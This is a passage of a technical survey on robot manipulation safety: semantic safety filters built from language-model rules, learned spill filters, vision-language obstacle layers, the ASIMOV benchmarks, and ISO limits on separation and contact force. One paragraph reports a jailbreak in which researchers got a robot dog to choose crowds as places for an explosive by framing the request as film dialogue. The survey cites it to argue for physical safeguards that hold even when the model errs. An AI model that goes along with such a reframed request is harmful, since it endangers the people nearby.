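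*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) avoids this link. A person steers the robot and selects the object it may touch, while a depth camera on the robot detects obstacles. The paper also describes an earlier system with distance sensors on a humanoid's arms, which can cover areas hidden from a camera on the head.

X-Safe also allows the filter to use different inputs from the policy. How much a separate sensor helps depends on what caused the failure:

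| Cause | Filter shares the policy's camera | Filter has its own camera of the same type | Filter has a different type of sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm blocks the view | Both fail | The filter may work if its camera has another angle | The filter may work if its sensor has another angle |
| The camera freezes | Both fail | The filter still works | The filter still works |
| The object is clear glass | Both can fail | Both can fail | An ultrasonic sensor may detect it |
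| The room is dark | Both can fail | Both can fail | A sensor that supplies its own signal may work |

If the policy and the filter use the same segmentation network, they can fail together even with separate sensors, because an object that the network doesn't recognize is missing from both. Other errors affect only the filter. For example, a bumped camera mount can put the filter's whole map in the wrong place, while a VLA that turns images directly into actions still reaches for the cup more or less correctly because it doesn't use the camera's measured position.

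None of these studies compared the same filter with shared and separate sensors. A fair test would deliberately block the policy's camera, freeze its image or make the image misleading, and then count how often the arm hit something, using an independent system to measure collisions.

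## Hazards that depend on what an object is

Some dangers depend on what the objects are, so a filter can miss them even with perfect measurements of every surface. Such a filter would let a robot carry a full cup of water 30 cm above a laptop, because the cup touches nothing on the way. A dry sponge could follow the same path harmlessly. The filter would also treat a knife 5 cm from a balloon the same whether the point or the handle faces the balloon.

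Kim and colleagues use the term *semantic safety* for avoiding hazards of this kind, which include breaking constraints that nobody stated and pursuing goals that the robot misunderstood. To prevent them, a filter needs some source of knowledge about objects, so the robot's safety depends on how good that knowledge is.

### Rules from a language model

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, asked a large language model, GPT-4o, which combinations of objects are dangerous. The robot first builds a 3D map from 50 to 200 depth-camera images and labels each object from a fixed list of categories. A program then tells the language model what the scene is, what the robot is holding and which other object to consider. It asks about three things:

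- *Position*: which of 12 spatial relationships are unsafe, such as a cup above a laptop or a candle under a balloon.
- *Caution*: whether the robot should approach the object more slowly.
- *Rotation*: whether the robot should keep the held object at the angle it had when the robot picked it up.

To forbid the space above a laptop, the software copies the laptop's measured points to a height beyond the arm's reach and fits a rounded solid around both sets. The solid fills the column of air over the laptop, and a barrier function keeps the end effector out of it. If the column has an oval cross-section with half-widths a and b, the function is

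h = (x/a)² + (y/b)² − 1

where x and y are the end effector's horizontal distances from the centre. In one demonstration, the filter let h fall by at most h² per second normally, and by a quarter of that with caution. Suppose a is 20 cm and the cup is 30 cm from the centre, moving straight towards it. Then h is 1.25, and the cup may approach at about 10 cm/s normally or 2.6 cm/s with caution.

The speed limit matters because spilled water keeps moving sideways as it falls. Water spilled from a cup 40 cm above the desk takes 0.29 seconds to land. If the cup is moving at 0.5 m/s, the water travels 14 cm sideways in that time and can reach a laptop that the cup never passed over. At 0.1 m/s, it travels 3 cm.

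The rotation rule is weaker than the position rule because Brunke and colleagues made it a penalty instead of a strict limit, so that the filter can more easily find a permitted movement. A cup 8 cm wide, filled to 1 cm below the rim, spills at a tilt of 14 degrees, and the filter may accept such a tilt to satisfy its strict limits. The rule also can't account for where a knife points. An arm can carry a knife past a balloon without rotating it, and the point may end up facing the balloon. A pointing rule would have to limit the angle between the blade and the line from the knife to the balloon, and recalculate that angle as the arm moves.

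The researchers tested the filter on a Franka arm steered by a person, with 40 recorded movements for each method. These are some of the results, as the average share of time in which the robot broke at least one rule, including the rules against collisions:

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter | Filter with object rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
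| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The researchers counted violations using the same object rules that the language model wrote for the filter, so the counts of zero show that the filter enforces its rules but not that the rules are right. If the model had overlooked the laptop, carrying water over it would not have counted as a violation.

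A separate test compared the language model's constraints with a list of more than 50 known ones. The model found 99% of those on the list, but only 60% of the constraints it named were correct. At those rates, a home with 100 real hazards would get 99 useful rules and 66 needless ones. When the researchers asked for all the constraints in one question, the model found 78%, and only 29% of those it named were correct. The researchers had adjusted the wording of the questions until the accuracy on this list was good enough, so accuracy may be lower in an unfamiliar home.

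An unnecessary rule makes the robot take a detour or prevents it from doing a task. If a rule is missing, the robot relies on ordinary collision avoidance, which allows it to hold the cup above the laptop. A wrong label can have the same effect, such as when the software labels the laptop as a tray. The experiments also assumed that nothing in the scene moved unless the robot moved it, so no rule would cover a phone that someone later slides under the cup.

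The rules do not have to slow the work. In a small user study, people moving a bottle completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it. Brunke and colleagues also applied the filter to imitation policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and from putting a pressurised spray can on a stove. They did not test it with a policy trained by RL.

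### Learning what leads to a spill

A forbidden region can protect a laptop, but it is hard to define one that stops an open bag of sweets from spilling, because a spill depends on where the robot holds the bag, how fast it lifts and how the bag bends. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a filter to predict spills from camera images.

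The filter uses a *world model*, a network that compresses images into a set of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how an action will change it. People label the images in which something has spilled. A classifier then learns a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for spills. The filter uses the same kind of safety value as Tayal and Nambi's method, calculated one step at a time:

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[ V(z′) ] )

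where z′ is the predicted next state. Suppose the bag hangs by its closed end and nothing has fallen out yet, so ℓ is 0.8. If even the best available action leads to a state with a value of −0.5, the present value is also −0.5. If lowering the bag leads to a value of 0.6, the present value is 0.6, and the robot can still prevent the spill.

Nakamura and colleagues used RL to train the value and a safety policy inside the world model, so the spills during this training were only predicted. On the robot, the filter carries out a proposed action only if the predicted next state has a value above 0.3. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

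Training the world model required real spills. The training data were 1,300 recordings of a physical Franka arm: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which a person lifted the bag without spilling, and 150 in which sweets spilled.

For the main hardware test, the researchers trained an imitation policy to lift the bag badly, using demonstrations in which people held it by the closed end. The opening was sealed from the inside during these demonstrations so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Three of the four spills with the filter were a single sweet each, and the fourth was 24% of the bag's contents. A second policy, trained on careful demonstrations, spilled one sweet in 15 runs without the filter and one in 15 with it, so the filter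 did not noticeably hinder good behaviour.

In simulation, the researchers compared the filter with a safety critic like the one Srinivasan and colleagues describe. A policy trained by RL had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Each row covers 50 runs.

| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with a penalty for toppling | 64% | 36% | 0% |
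| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter's advantage is that it allows the robot to touch and tilt the neighbouring blocks as long as they don't fall. In one recorded failure, the value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure only at step 28, after they had fallen. Even with the filter, a block toppled in one run in five.

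The people who label the images decide what counts as unsafe. If they don't label water on the table as unsafe, the filter won't learn to prevent it. The world model can also be wrong about what an action will do. The researchers replayed a movement known to cause spills, using bags and surroundings that were not in the training data. The filter prevented spills with different-coloured Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the classic bag, it began to intervene too late. The researchers suspect that the network recognised the bags as similar but predicted their movement incorrectly.

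The later *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* specifies hazards in words, but this does not correct a world model that wrongly predicts how a stiff bag will move. A filter could instead treat unfamiliarity as a hazard, for example by running several world models and intervening when their predictions disagree. It would need a fallback other than the learned safety policy, because that policy relies on the same kind of prediction. Stopping and asking a person would be safer when the robot can stop without spilling.

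### A model that picks the obstacle

*VLSA* adds a constraint layer called AEGIS to a trained VLA without retraining it, whereas SafeVLA changes the policy itself. A vision-language model receives a camera image and the instruction, and names the one obstacle most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. An image detector finds the carton, and two depth cameras measure it. The software then fits an ellipsoid around the carton, and a barrier function keeps the gripper's ellipsoid clear of the carton's.

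The researchers built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 16 tasks, two obstacle arrangements for each task and 1,600 episodes in total. They ran π0.5 with and without the layer, once with the gripper's angle fixed and once with it free to turn.

| Gripper | Layer | No collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed angle | None | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Fixed angle | AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Free to turn | None | 17.1% | 57.8% |
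| Free to turn | AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The filter improved success as well as safety, because without it the arm often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the object it needed. Success fell only in the group of long tasks where the gripper was free to turn, from 54.3% to 46.3%. A probable reason is that detours can take the arm to heights that were rare in the VLA's training data, where the VLA behaves erratically.

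A collision does not end an episode, so the success rate includes attempts in which the robot hit something. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* reports that, in one arrangement, AEGIS completed the task in 92% of attempts but avoided collisions in only 32%. At least 60% of attempts therefore both completed the task and hit something.

*VLSA* includes a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, but the proof holds only if the vision-language model chose correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The remaining collisions happened mainly because the system chose the wrong obstacle, located it wrongly or discarded too many of its measured points. Some also involved parts of the arm that the layer doesn't protect. If the model names the milk carton when a glass is in the way, the glass gets no protection.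 Protecting every detected object reduces this risk, and it improved safety in the tests by Zhen and colleagues.

The layer also makes little use of the vision-language model, which only chooses the object to avoid. The resulting rule only prevents contact, so the robot could still carry a cup of water over a laptop. The researchers tested the layer on a physical Franka arm in two tasks. Their video shows it avoiding obstacles that π0.5 hit, but they published no collision rates for these tests.

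### Context and fixed limits

In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that robots controlled by foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, need safety measures that account for context. According to *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), a summary from GRASP Lab, the robotics laboratory where several of them work, their main point is that an ordinary request can become dangerous because of what is in the room. For example, pouring hot water into a mug is fine unless someone's hand is in the way. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the circumstances, but a kitchen robot that refused all pouring would be useless.

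Proposed safeguards include written rules for the foundation model, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that show which actions are safe. Robey says that shutting a robot down at fixed limits was often enough when developers could anticipate most risks, but that robots now encounter too many different situations for that.

Barez, one of the paper's co-authors, puts more emphasis on fixed limits. His *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) calls for safeguards that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. In a test he describes, researchers got a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as places to put an explosive by phrasing the request as film dialogue. A model's judgement should not be the last safeguard if rewording a request can defeat it.

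*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *action safety*, whether a movement is physically possible and stays within its limits, from *decision safety*, whether the movement is appropriate in the situation. It adds a third requirement, that the robot act in line with people's intentions and norms. A robot can satisfy one of these and fail another, for example by pouring water slowly and smoothly onto a laptop.

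Fixed limits on a robot's motion are not enough when it is holding a kettle. A speed limit does not stop the robot from pouring water onto a keyboard instead of into a mug. An emergency brake may even make things worse, because an arm that freezes mid-pour holds the kettle tilted and the water keeps flowing. A safe stop would first tilt the kettle back, so the emergency procedure also depends on what the robot is holding.

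But the experiments above also show how often judgements about context fail. It therefore seems best to use these judgements only to tighten the fixed limits. The robot then still has its ordinary limits on speed and force if a language model overlooks the laptop. If the model reports a hazard that doesn't exist, the robot takes longer or leaves the task undone.

The limits on speed and force should still apply around any object that a model has exempted from collision checks, in case the model exempted the wrong one.

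### What ASIMOV measures

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports the first results from ASIMOV, a set of benchmarks that test whether AI models recognise physical danger. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, both now old models, each scored about 90% on questions based on injuries reported by hospitals. Gemini scored 83.6% across the whole set.

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines the score as the share of safe-or-unsafe judgements that match those of people. The score counts missed hazards and false alarms together, so if half the questions describe a hazard, a model that scores 90% might miss a fifth of the hazards or none of them. Brunke and colleagues give separate figures for their language model, which are more useful for designing a filter.

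*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. According to *ARC* (2026), it tests whether models recognise the risk of injury, follow a particular robot's limits (such as a maximum force), and notice danger as it develops in a video. Models did worse with images and video than with text, and had trouble following the robot's limits. Smaller models did worse than large ones, which is a problem because robots need quick answers and smaller models are usually faster.

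The newest results are for Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026. The model plans a task and calls on a vision-language-action (VLA) model to carry out the movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that ER 2 followed physical safety instructions and detected people nearby significantly better than its predecessor, and better than other leading models. These are the developer's own results, and Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* points out the lack of independent tests.

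Google DeepMind also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses to make an unsafe request to a VLA, recognises when a task is impossible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. These tests are closer to a robot's actual work than questions about injuries. But the VLA can still carry out a reasonable request badly.

A model that recognises a hazard may still fail to avoid it because its timing is off. It could answer correctly that coffee damages a laptop, for example, and still stop pouring too late. In a separate test, ER 2 had to find important moments in videos, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It reached 91.3% accuracy, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. At a pouring rate of 30 ml per second, that error amounts to 29 ml, which can overfill a cup.

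To avoid a hazard, a robot has to recognise it, locate the objects, choose a safe action and carry it out in time. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, all four succeed only 81% of the time. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, says that benchmarks based on text responses only partly cover the consequences of physical action. A better test would put the robot in the scene that a benchmark question describes and record what happens. In simulation, the liquid and heat damage scores of Balaji and colleagues could be used to measure the results of spills and burns.

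*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* suggests that closing the gaps it found would help AI systems meet industrial reliability standards for safety functions. *ARC* cautions that passing ASIMOV-Agentic does not certify a whole robot or establish what it may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells developers not to use the model for safety-critical work, including where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably damage property.

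## When a person is within reach

A person near a robot can move without warning, and may have to be close to work with it. Industrial standards describe two main ways to let people work close to a robot. *Speed and separation monitoring* stops the robot before anyone can touch it. *Power and force limiting* permits contact but keeps it too weak to cause pain or injury.

### Keeping a distance

ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that work alongside people, defines the smallest permitted distance as a sum:

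S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it reacts.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
- C allows for a hand or arm that reaches in ahead of the detected body.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the person's and the robot's positions.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* calculates the first three terms from speeds and times. For example, a person might walk at 1.6 m/s towards the arm from the sensor error budget, which moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s². The assumed reach allowance is 10 cm, and the assumed position uncertainty is 5 cm.

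| Term | Arm at 0.5 m/s | Arm at 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 48 cm | 22.4 cm |
| Robot's movement before it reacts | 5 cm | 1 cm |
| Braking distance | 5 cm | 0.2 cm |
| Reach allowance | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Position uncertainty | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Total | 73 cm | 38.6 cm |

Most of the distance that a robot must keep from a person allows for the person's movement, so even a very slow arm has to stop while the person is still more than a third of a metre away. This rules out handing over an object while the arm is moving. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool, and anything attached to it, in the space the robot may sweep through while stopping. A robot holding a hammer that sticks out 30 cm towards the person therefore has to stop when the person is 30 cm farther away.

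### Limiting the contact

Power and force limiting keeps a robot's contact with a person below limits based on pain. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes the study behind these limits, in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second as for steady contact. The limits may be too high for a child because the study tested only adults.

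The specification treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k. A force limit F_max then gives an energy limit:

E_max = F_max² / (2k)

If a hand has a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, a limit of 271 newtons corresponds to 0.49 joules. The highest permitted speed follows from the energy:

v_max = √(2E_max / μ)

Here μ is the reduced mass from the impact formula, which combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) notes that this calculation assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the body part absorbs all the energy.

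*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) lists energy limits for blunt contact from the final draft of the 2025 robot standard. The speeds below are for an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg and a body part trapped against something solid, so the reduced mass μ is the full 4 kg.

| Body part | Energy limit | Highest speed |
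|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.49 m/s |
| Lower arm | 1.3 J | 0.81 m/s |
| Upper arm | 1.5 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.89 m/s |

A hand that is free to move is pushed away when the robot hits it. With an effective mass of 0.6 kg for the hand, the reduced mass μ of the hand and robot falls to 0.52 kg and the permitted speed rises to 1.37 m/s. If trapping the hand cannot be ruled out, the robot has to use the lower speed permitted for a trapped hand.

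The rules are less clear about a blow that traps a hand for only a moment. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper named after the specification, points out that such a contact counts as steady by one definition and brief by another. It identifies four ways to carry out the same risk assessment. The limit for brief contact is at least twice the limit for steady contact, so the choice of method can decide whether a robot passes.

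The draft standard also has a simpler mode, which treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Thumm and colleagues object that this mode lets heavy robots exceed the force limits and is suitable only for blunt shapes. A 4 kg arm moving at 0.25 m/s has 0.125 joules of kinetic energy, slightly above the limit for the face.

### How a tool voids the limit

The limits in the table apply to the rounded surfaces of a bare arm. For sharper shapes, no ISO standard specifies force limits, so Thumm and colleagues took energy limits from injury experiments. These are their values for the hand:

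| Shape | Hand trapped | Speed of a 4 kg arm | Hand free to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 m/s | 0.49 J |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.9 J |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 0.16 m/s | 2.0 J |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J |

When a robot picks up a tool with an edge, the energy permitted in a collision that traps a person's hand falls by a factor of almost 25, and the permitted speed falls by a factor of five. At 0.25 m/s, a 4 kg arm would have six times the energy permitted for an edge.

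The limits in the last column appear to allow a harder blow from a wedge than from a blunt surface, probably because the blunt limits mark the onset of pain and the others mark damage to the skin. A contact within the wedge limit could therefore still hurt. The experiments also used substitutes for human skin, and Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin responds as animal dew claws do.

Limits on force and energy do not prevent burns from a hot tip. A soldering iron that rests on a hand with 1 newton of force satisfies every such limit and still causes a burn, so the robot has to keep the tip away from people or cover it.

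A heavy load adds to the arm's effective mass. If the 4 kg arm picks up 5 kg, the permitted speed near a trapped hand decreases from 0.49 to 0.33 m/s. If the robot drops the load, the load gains 49 joules in a one-metre fall, which is a hundred times the energy limit for a hand.

### How the two ISO documents now relate

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the complete installation, including its tools. ISO published new editions of both in 2025. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, part 2 now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, including both ways of letting people near the arm. Part 1 now includes the requirements for robots intended for collaborative use, according to The Robot Report.

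ISO's catalogue entry for the older specification, ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), still lists it as published but has marked it for revision since June 2025. According to the specification's introduction, the limit values are expected to change. *Collaborative Safety*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, describes a successor project on thresholds for the human body that also began in June 2025. ISO 10218:2025 is therefore the main reference for a new installation, and its contact limits may change when the successor appears.

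Neither document covers home robots. ISO/TS 15066 applies only to industrial robots. The scope of part 2 excludes consumer products, service robots and places open to the public (ISO, 2025). It also excludes the hazards of dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acid, and the movement of arms mounted on mobile platforms. The makers of a kitchen robot can use the limits, but they cannot claim that meeting them satisfies a standard for kitchens.

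### An RL policy that stops in time

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) applied separation monitoring to a policy while it was still learning. In simulation, a six-joint arm on a table had to reach target positions while a person walked up and worked with a wrench. They took the person's movements from a motion-capture recording and varied the position and starting time.

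The policy chose a new intermediate position every 200 milliseconds, but the safety filter checked the movement every 4 milliseconds. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 40 cm between two policy decisions and 8 mm between two checks. Each check was a reachability analysis, as in RAIL, but it also covered the person's possible movements. The filter calculated all the space the person's body could reach before the robot could stop, assuming that no part of the body moved faster than 2 m/s. If the arm's path would enter that space, the arm made the last braking movement the filter had approved.

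The arm is guaranteed to have stopped before any contact. This guarantee requires measurements of the person's joints with a known maximum error, such as those from a motion-capture system, and a controller that follows the planned movement exactly.

With random targets, a policy without the filter hit the person in about 20% of episodes. With the filter, the arm never hit the person while it was moving. Both policies reached about 65% of targets. About 10% of the filtered episodes ended when the simulated person, who did not react to the robot, walked into the stopped arm. This contact is fairly harmless if the gripper is empty, but it could injure someone if the arm is holding a knife.

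In a second test, the person stood on the shortest route to the target. The unfiltered policy still collided in about 25% of episodes at the end of training and never learned to get past the person. The filtered policy learned to go around them, probably because collisions no longer ended its practice early. A large penalty for collisions had not helped the unfiltered policy in the random-target test.

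### Allowing weak contact

A robot that stops whenever contact is possible wastes time when people work close by. SARA shield, a later framework by Thumm and colleagues, lets the arm keep moving if the energy of a possible contact would stay within the limit for the body part and the shape of the tool.

The filter first checks whether the contact could trap the person. It rules this out if the gap between the arm and the nearest fixed surface is wider than the body part, or if every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the surface. The same check covers gaps between two parts of the robot. If trapping is possible, the lower energy limit applies.

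The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, then simulated how far a robot arm would get along a fixed path beside them. Each figure is for a blunt tool and is a share of the distance the arm would cover without any safeguard.

| Safeguard | Path covered |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
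| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| Limit energy, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| Limit energy, with the check for trapping | 92.6% |

Using a sharp tool hardly changed the last figure, because most possible contacts left the person free to move. A physical arm set up for an edged tool covered 93.7% of its path with the full method, compared with 55.9% when it stopped at the last safe moment.

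The researchers also drove the arm against a force-measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tried four tool shapes and five body parts, five times each, and no reading exceeded its limit. This confirms that the robot stays within the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits for sharp tools prevent injury. None of these tests used an RL policy, although the researchers based the filter on the earlier filter for RL and intend it for autonomous robots.

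The guarantee holds only if no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, the error and delay in measuring the person's pose have known limits, and the filter has a map of every surface that could trap someone. It also requires that the person not move into a harmful contact. This is a substantial condition because a 0.6 kg hand moving at 1.6 m/s carries 0.77 joules by itself, more than the limit for a blunt contact.

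Both papers take their limit on human speed from ISO 13855, but one uses 1.6 m/s and the other uses 2 m/s. The arm in the first example needs 0.3 seconds to react and stop, so the higher speed adds 12 cm to the required distance. Someone who stumbles or lunges may move faster than either limit.

### Training for a gentle touch

In some tasks the robot is supposed to touch the person. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) used RL in a simulator to train a policy to take small objects, such as screws, from an open palm. A flat 0.5 kg plate took the place of the hand. The policy used the positions of the gripper and the hand, and the gripper's speed, to choose the next small movement.

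The policy earned 500 points for reaching the object. At contact, the reward also changed by 2 × (50 − F) points, where F is the force on the hand in newtons and 50 newtons is the researchers' threshold for discomfort. A touch at 10 newtons therefore earned 580 points and one at 60 newtons earned 480. Gentler contact earned more, but the force would have had to reach 300 newtons to cancel the 500 points for reaching the object. Two further terms were meant to discourage jerky movements and a fast final approach.

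In simulation, a policy trained only to reach the hand exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of attempts. Adding the force term to the reward reduced this to 13%, and using the full reward reduced it to 0.2%. The paper also reports one violation in 1,000 attempts, which would be 0.1%. The full policy succeeded in about 87% of attempts, compared with 56% for a Lagrangian method with the same violation rate.

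For the physical robot, a UR3e arm, the researchers added a filter that keeps the gripper's kinetic energy below 0.30 joules. They assumed a moving mass of 0.93 kg, so the filter slows any movement faster than 0.80 m/s. Twelve people each handed over five objects in two positions, three times each, for a total of 360 handovers. The force on the palm stayed below 10 newtons in every handover and below 7 newtons in 95% of them.

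These are good results for a robot touching people, but in 30 separate reaching tests, the arm came within 1 cm of its target only half the time. The researchers had also told the participants to be cautious, and some of them helped complete the handover by moving their hands.

The filter also guarantees less than Mulkana and colleagues claim. They say the energy limit keeps the force below 50 newtons, but the force also depends on stiffness. By the impact formula, a 0.93 kg gripper moving at 0.80 m/s produces about 133 newtons when it hits a hand that is free to move, if the contact stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre. If the arm's effective mass were 3 kg, it would carry 0.97 joules at the same speed, twice the limit for a hand. The slow approach and soft palms therefore probably did more than the filter to keep forces low in the experiment. The researchers ran no handovers without the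 filter, so its contribution is unknown.

The methods differ most in what they assume about the person:

| Method | Person's movement | Sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Thumm and Althoff | At most 2 m/s | Joint positions with a known largest error |
| Thumm and colleagues | At most 1.6 m/s, and not into harmful contact | Pose with known largest error and delay, plus a map of fixed surfaces |
| Mulkana and colleagues | No stated speed limit; the hand waits for the robot | Hand position for the policy; the energy filter does not need it |

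An energy filter that ignores the hand's position keeps working when the camera fails. It also slows the robot when nobody is near.

### What needs proof apart from the policy

A developer cannot prove that a large learned policy will never command a dangerous movement. The standards instead set requirements for *safety functions*, such as stopping the robot or monitoring its speed. IDEC, a maker of industrial safety components, says ISO 10218:2025 has a binding annex on how well these functions must perform. The requirements depend partly on the robot's mass, force and speed. According to IBF Solutions, the safety functions of very weak robots usually need to meet only performance level b, the second lowest of five levels of reliability.

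A policy can choose the robot's movements without being proven safe itself, as long as the safety functions work whatever it commands. People's safety depends on those functions, so they need separate proof. They are the stop, the limits on speed and force, the monitoring of distance, and the detection of people that this monitoring relies on. Reducing force through the reward, as ContactRL does, does not replace any of them.

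If a neural network detects the people, it becomes part of a safety function. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, which examines this case, points out that two general standards for safety-related control systems, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508, require validated reaction times that include the longest possible computing time and the effect of hardware faults. Thumm and Althoff report an average of 0.5 milliseconds per check on a laptop, which is fast enough for research, but an average does not meet this requirement.

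### When cutting the power is dangerous

An emergency stop on a fixed arm usually cuts the motors' power while brakes hold the joints. If a person's hand is trapped, the brakes may keep it trapped. A gripper that needs power to stay closed drops its load when the power is cut, so a robot that carries heavy or sharp things needs a gripper that stays shut without power.

A robot that balances on two legs has no safe position to freeze in. If it loses power, "it can fall over and crush you," says Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore in a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint in July 2026. Some humanoids now weigh close to 200 pounds (90 kg). If an 80 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.9 m, the fall releases about 700 joules, more than 400 times the contact limit for the chest.

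The German company Neura Robotics says that after a fault, its 80 kg humanoid tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. That still requires some working motors and sensors. Dexmate, a company in California, avoids the problem by putting its robot's battery and electronics in a low, wheeled base.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that fall when they lose power. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that it will cover two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots in industry, because the experts could not agree on what counts as a humanoid. Carole Franklin, director of standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, describes falling as one of the new hazards the standard has to address. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Publication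 is planned for about May 2028, and until then makers have to work out for themselves what a safe stop is.

### What has happened so far

Mint's report mentions two recent mishaps from viral videos. A humanoid danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. The report cites no investigation, lawsuit or medical finding for either, so neither is an established case of serious injury, and their causes remain uncertain.

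It also does not identify what controlled the robots. A policy trained by RL, a preset routine or a remote operator could have produced either movement, so the videos are not evidence for or against RL.

Humanoid makers told the newspaper that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed someone. These companies have an interest in saying so, and their statement doesn't cover the industrial arms that ISO 10218 was written for. Few people have worked within a humanoid's reach so far. Agility, an Oregon company, has placed robots in an auto-parts factory, but they still work inside a Plexiglas cage.
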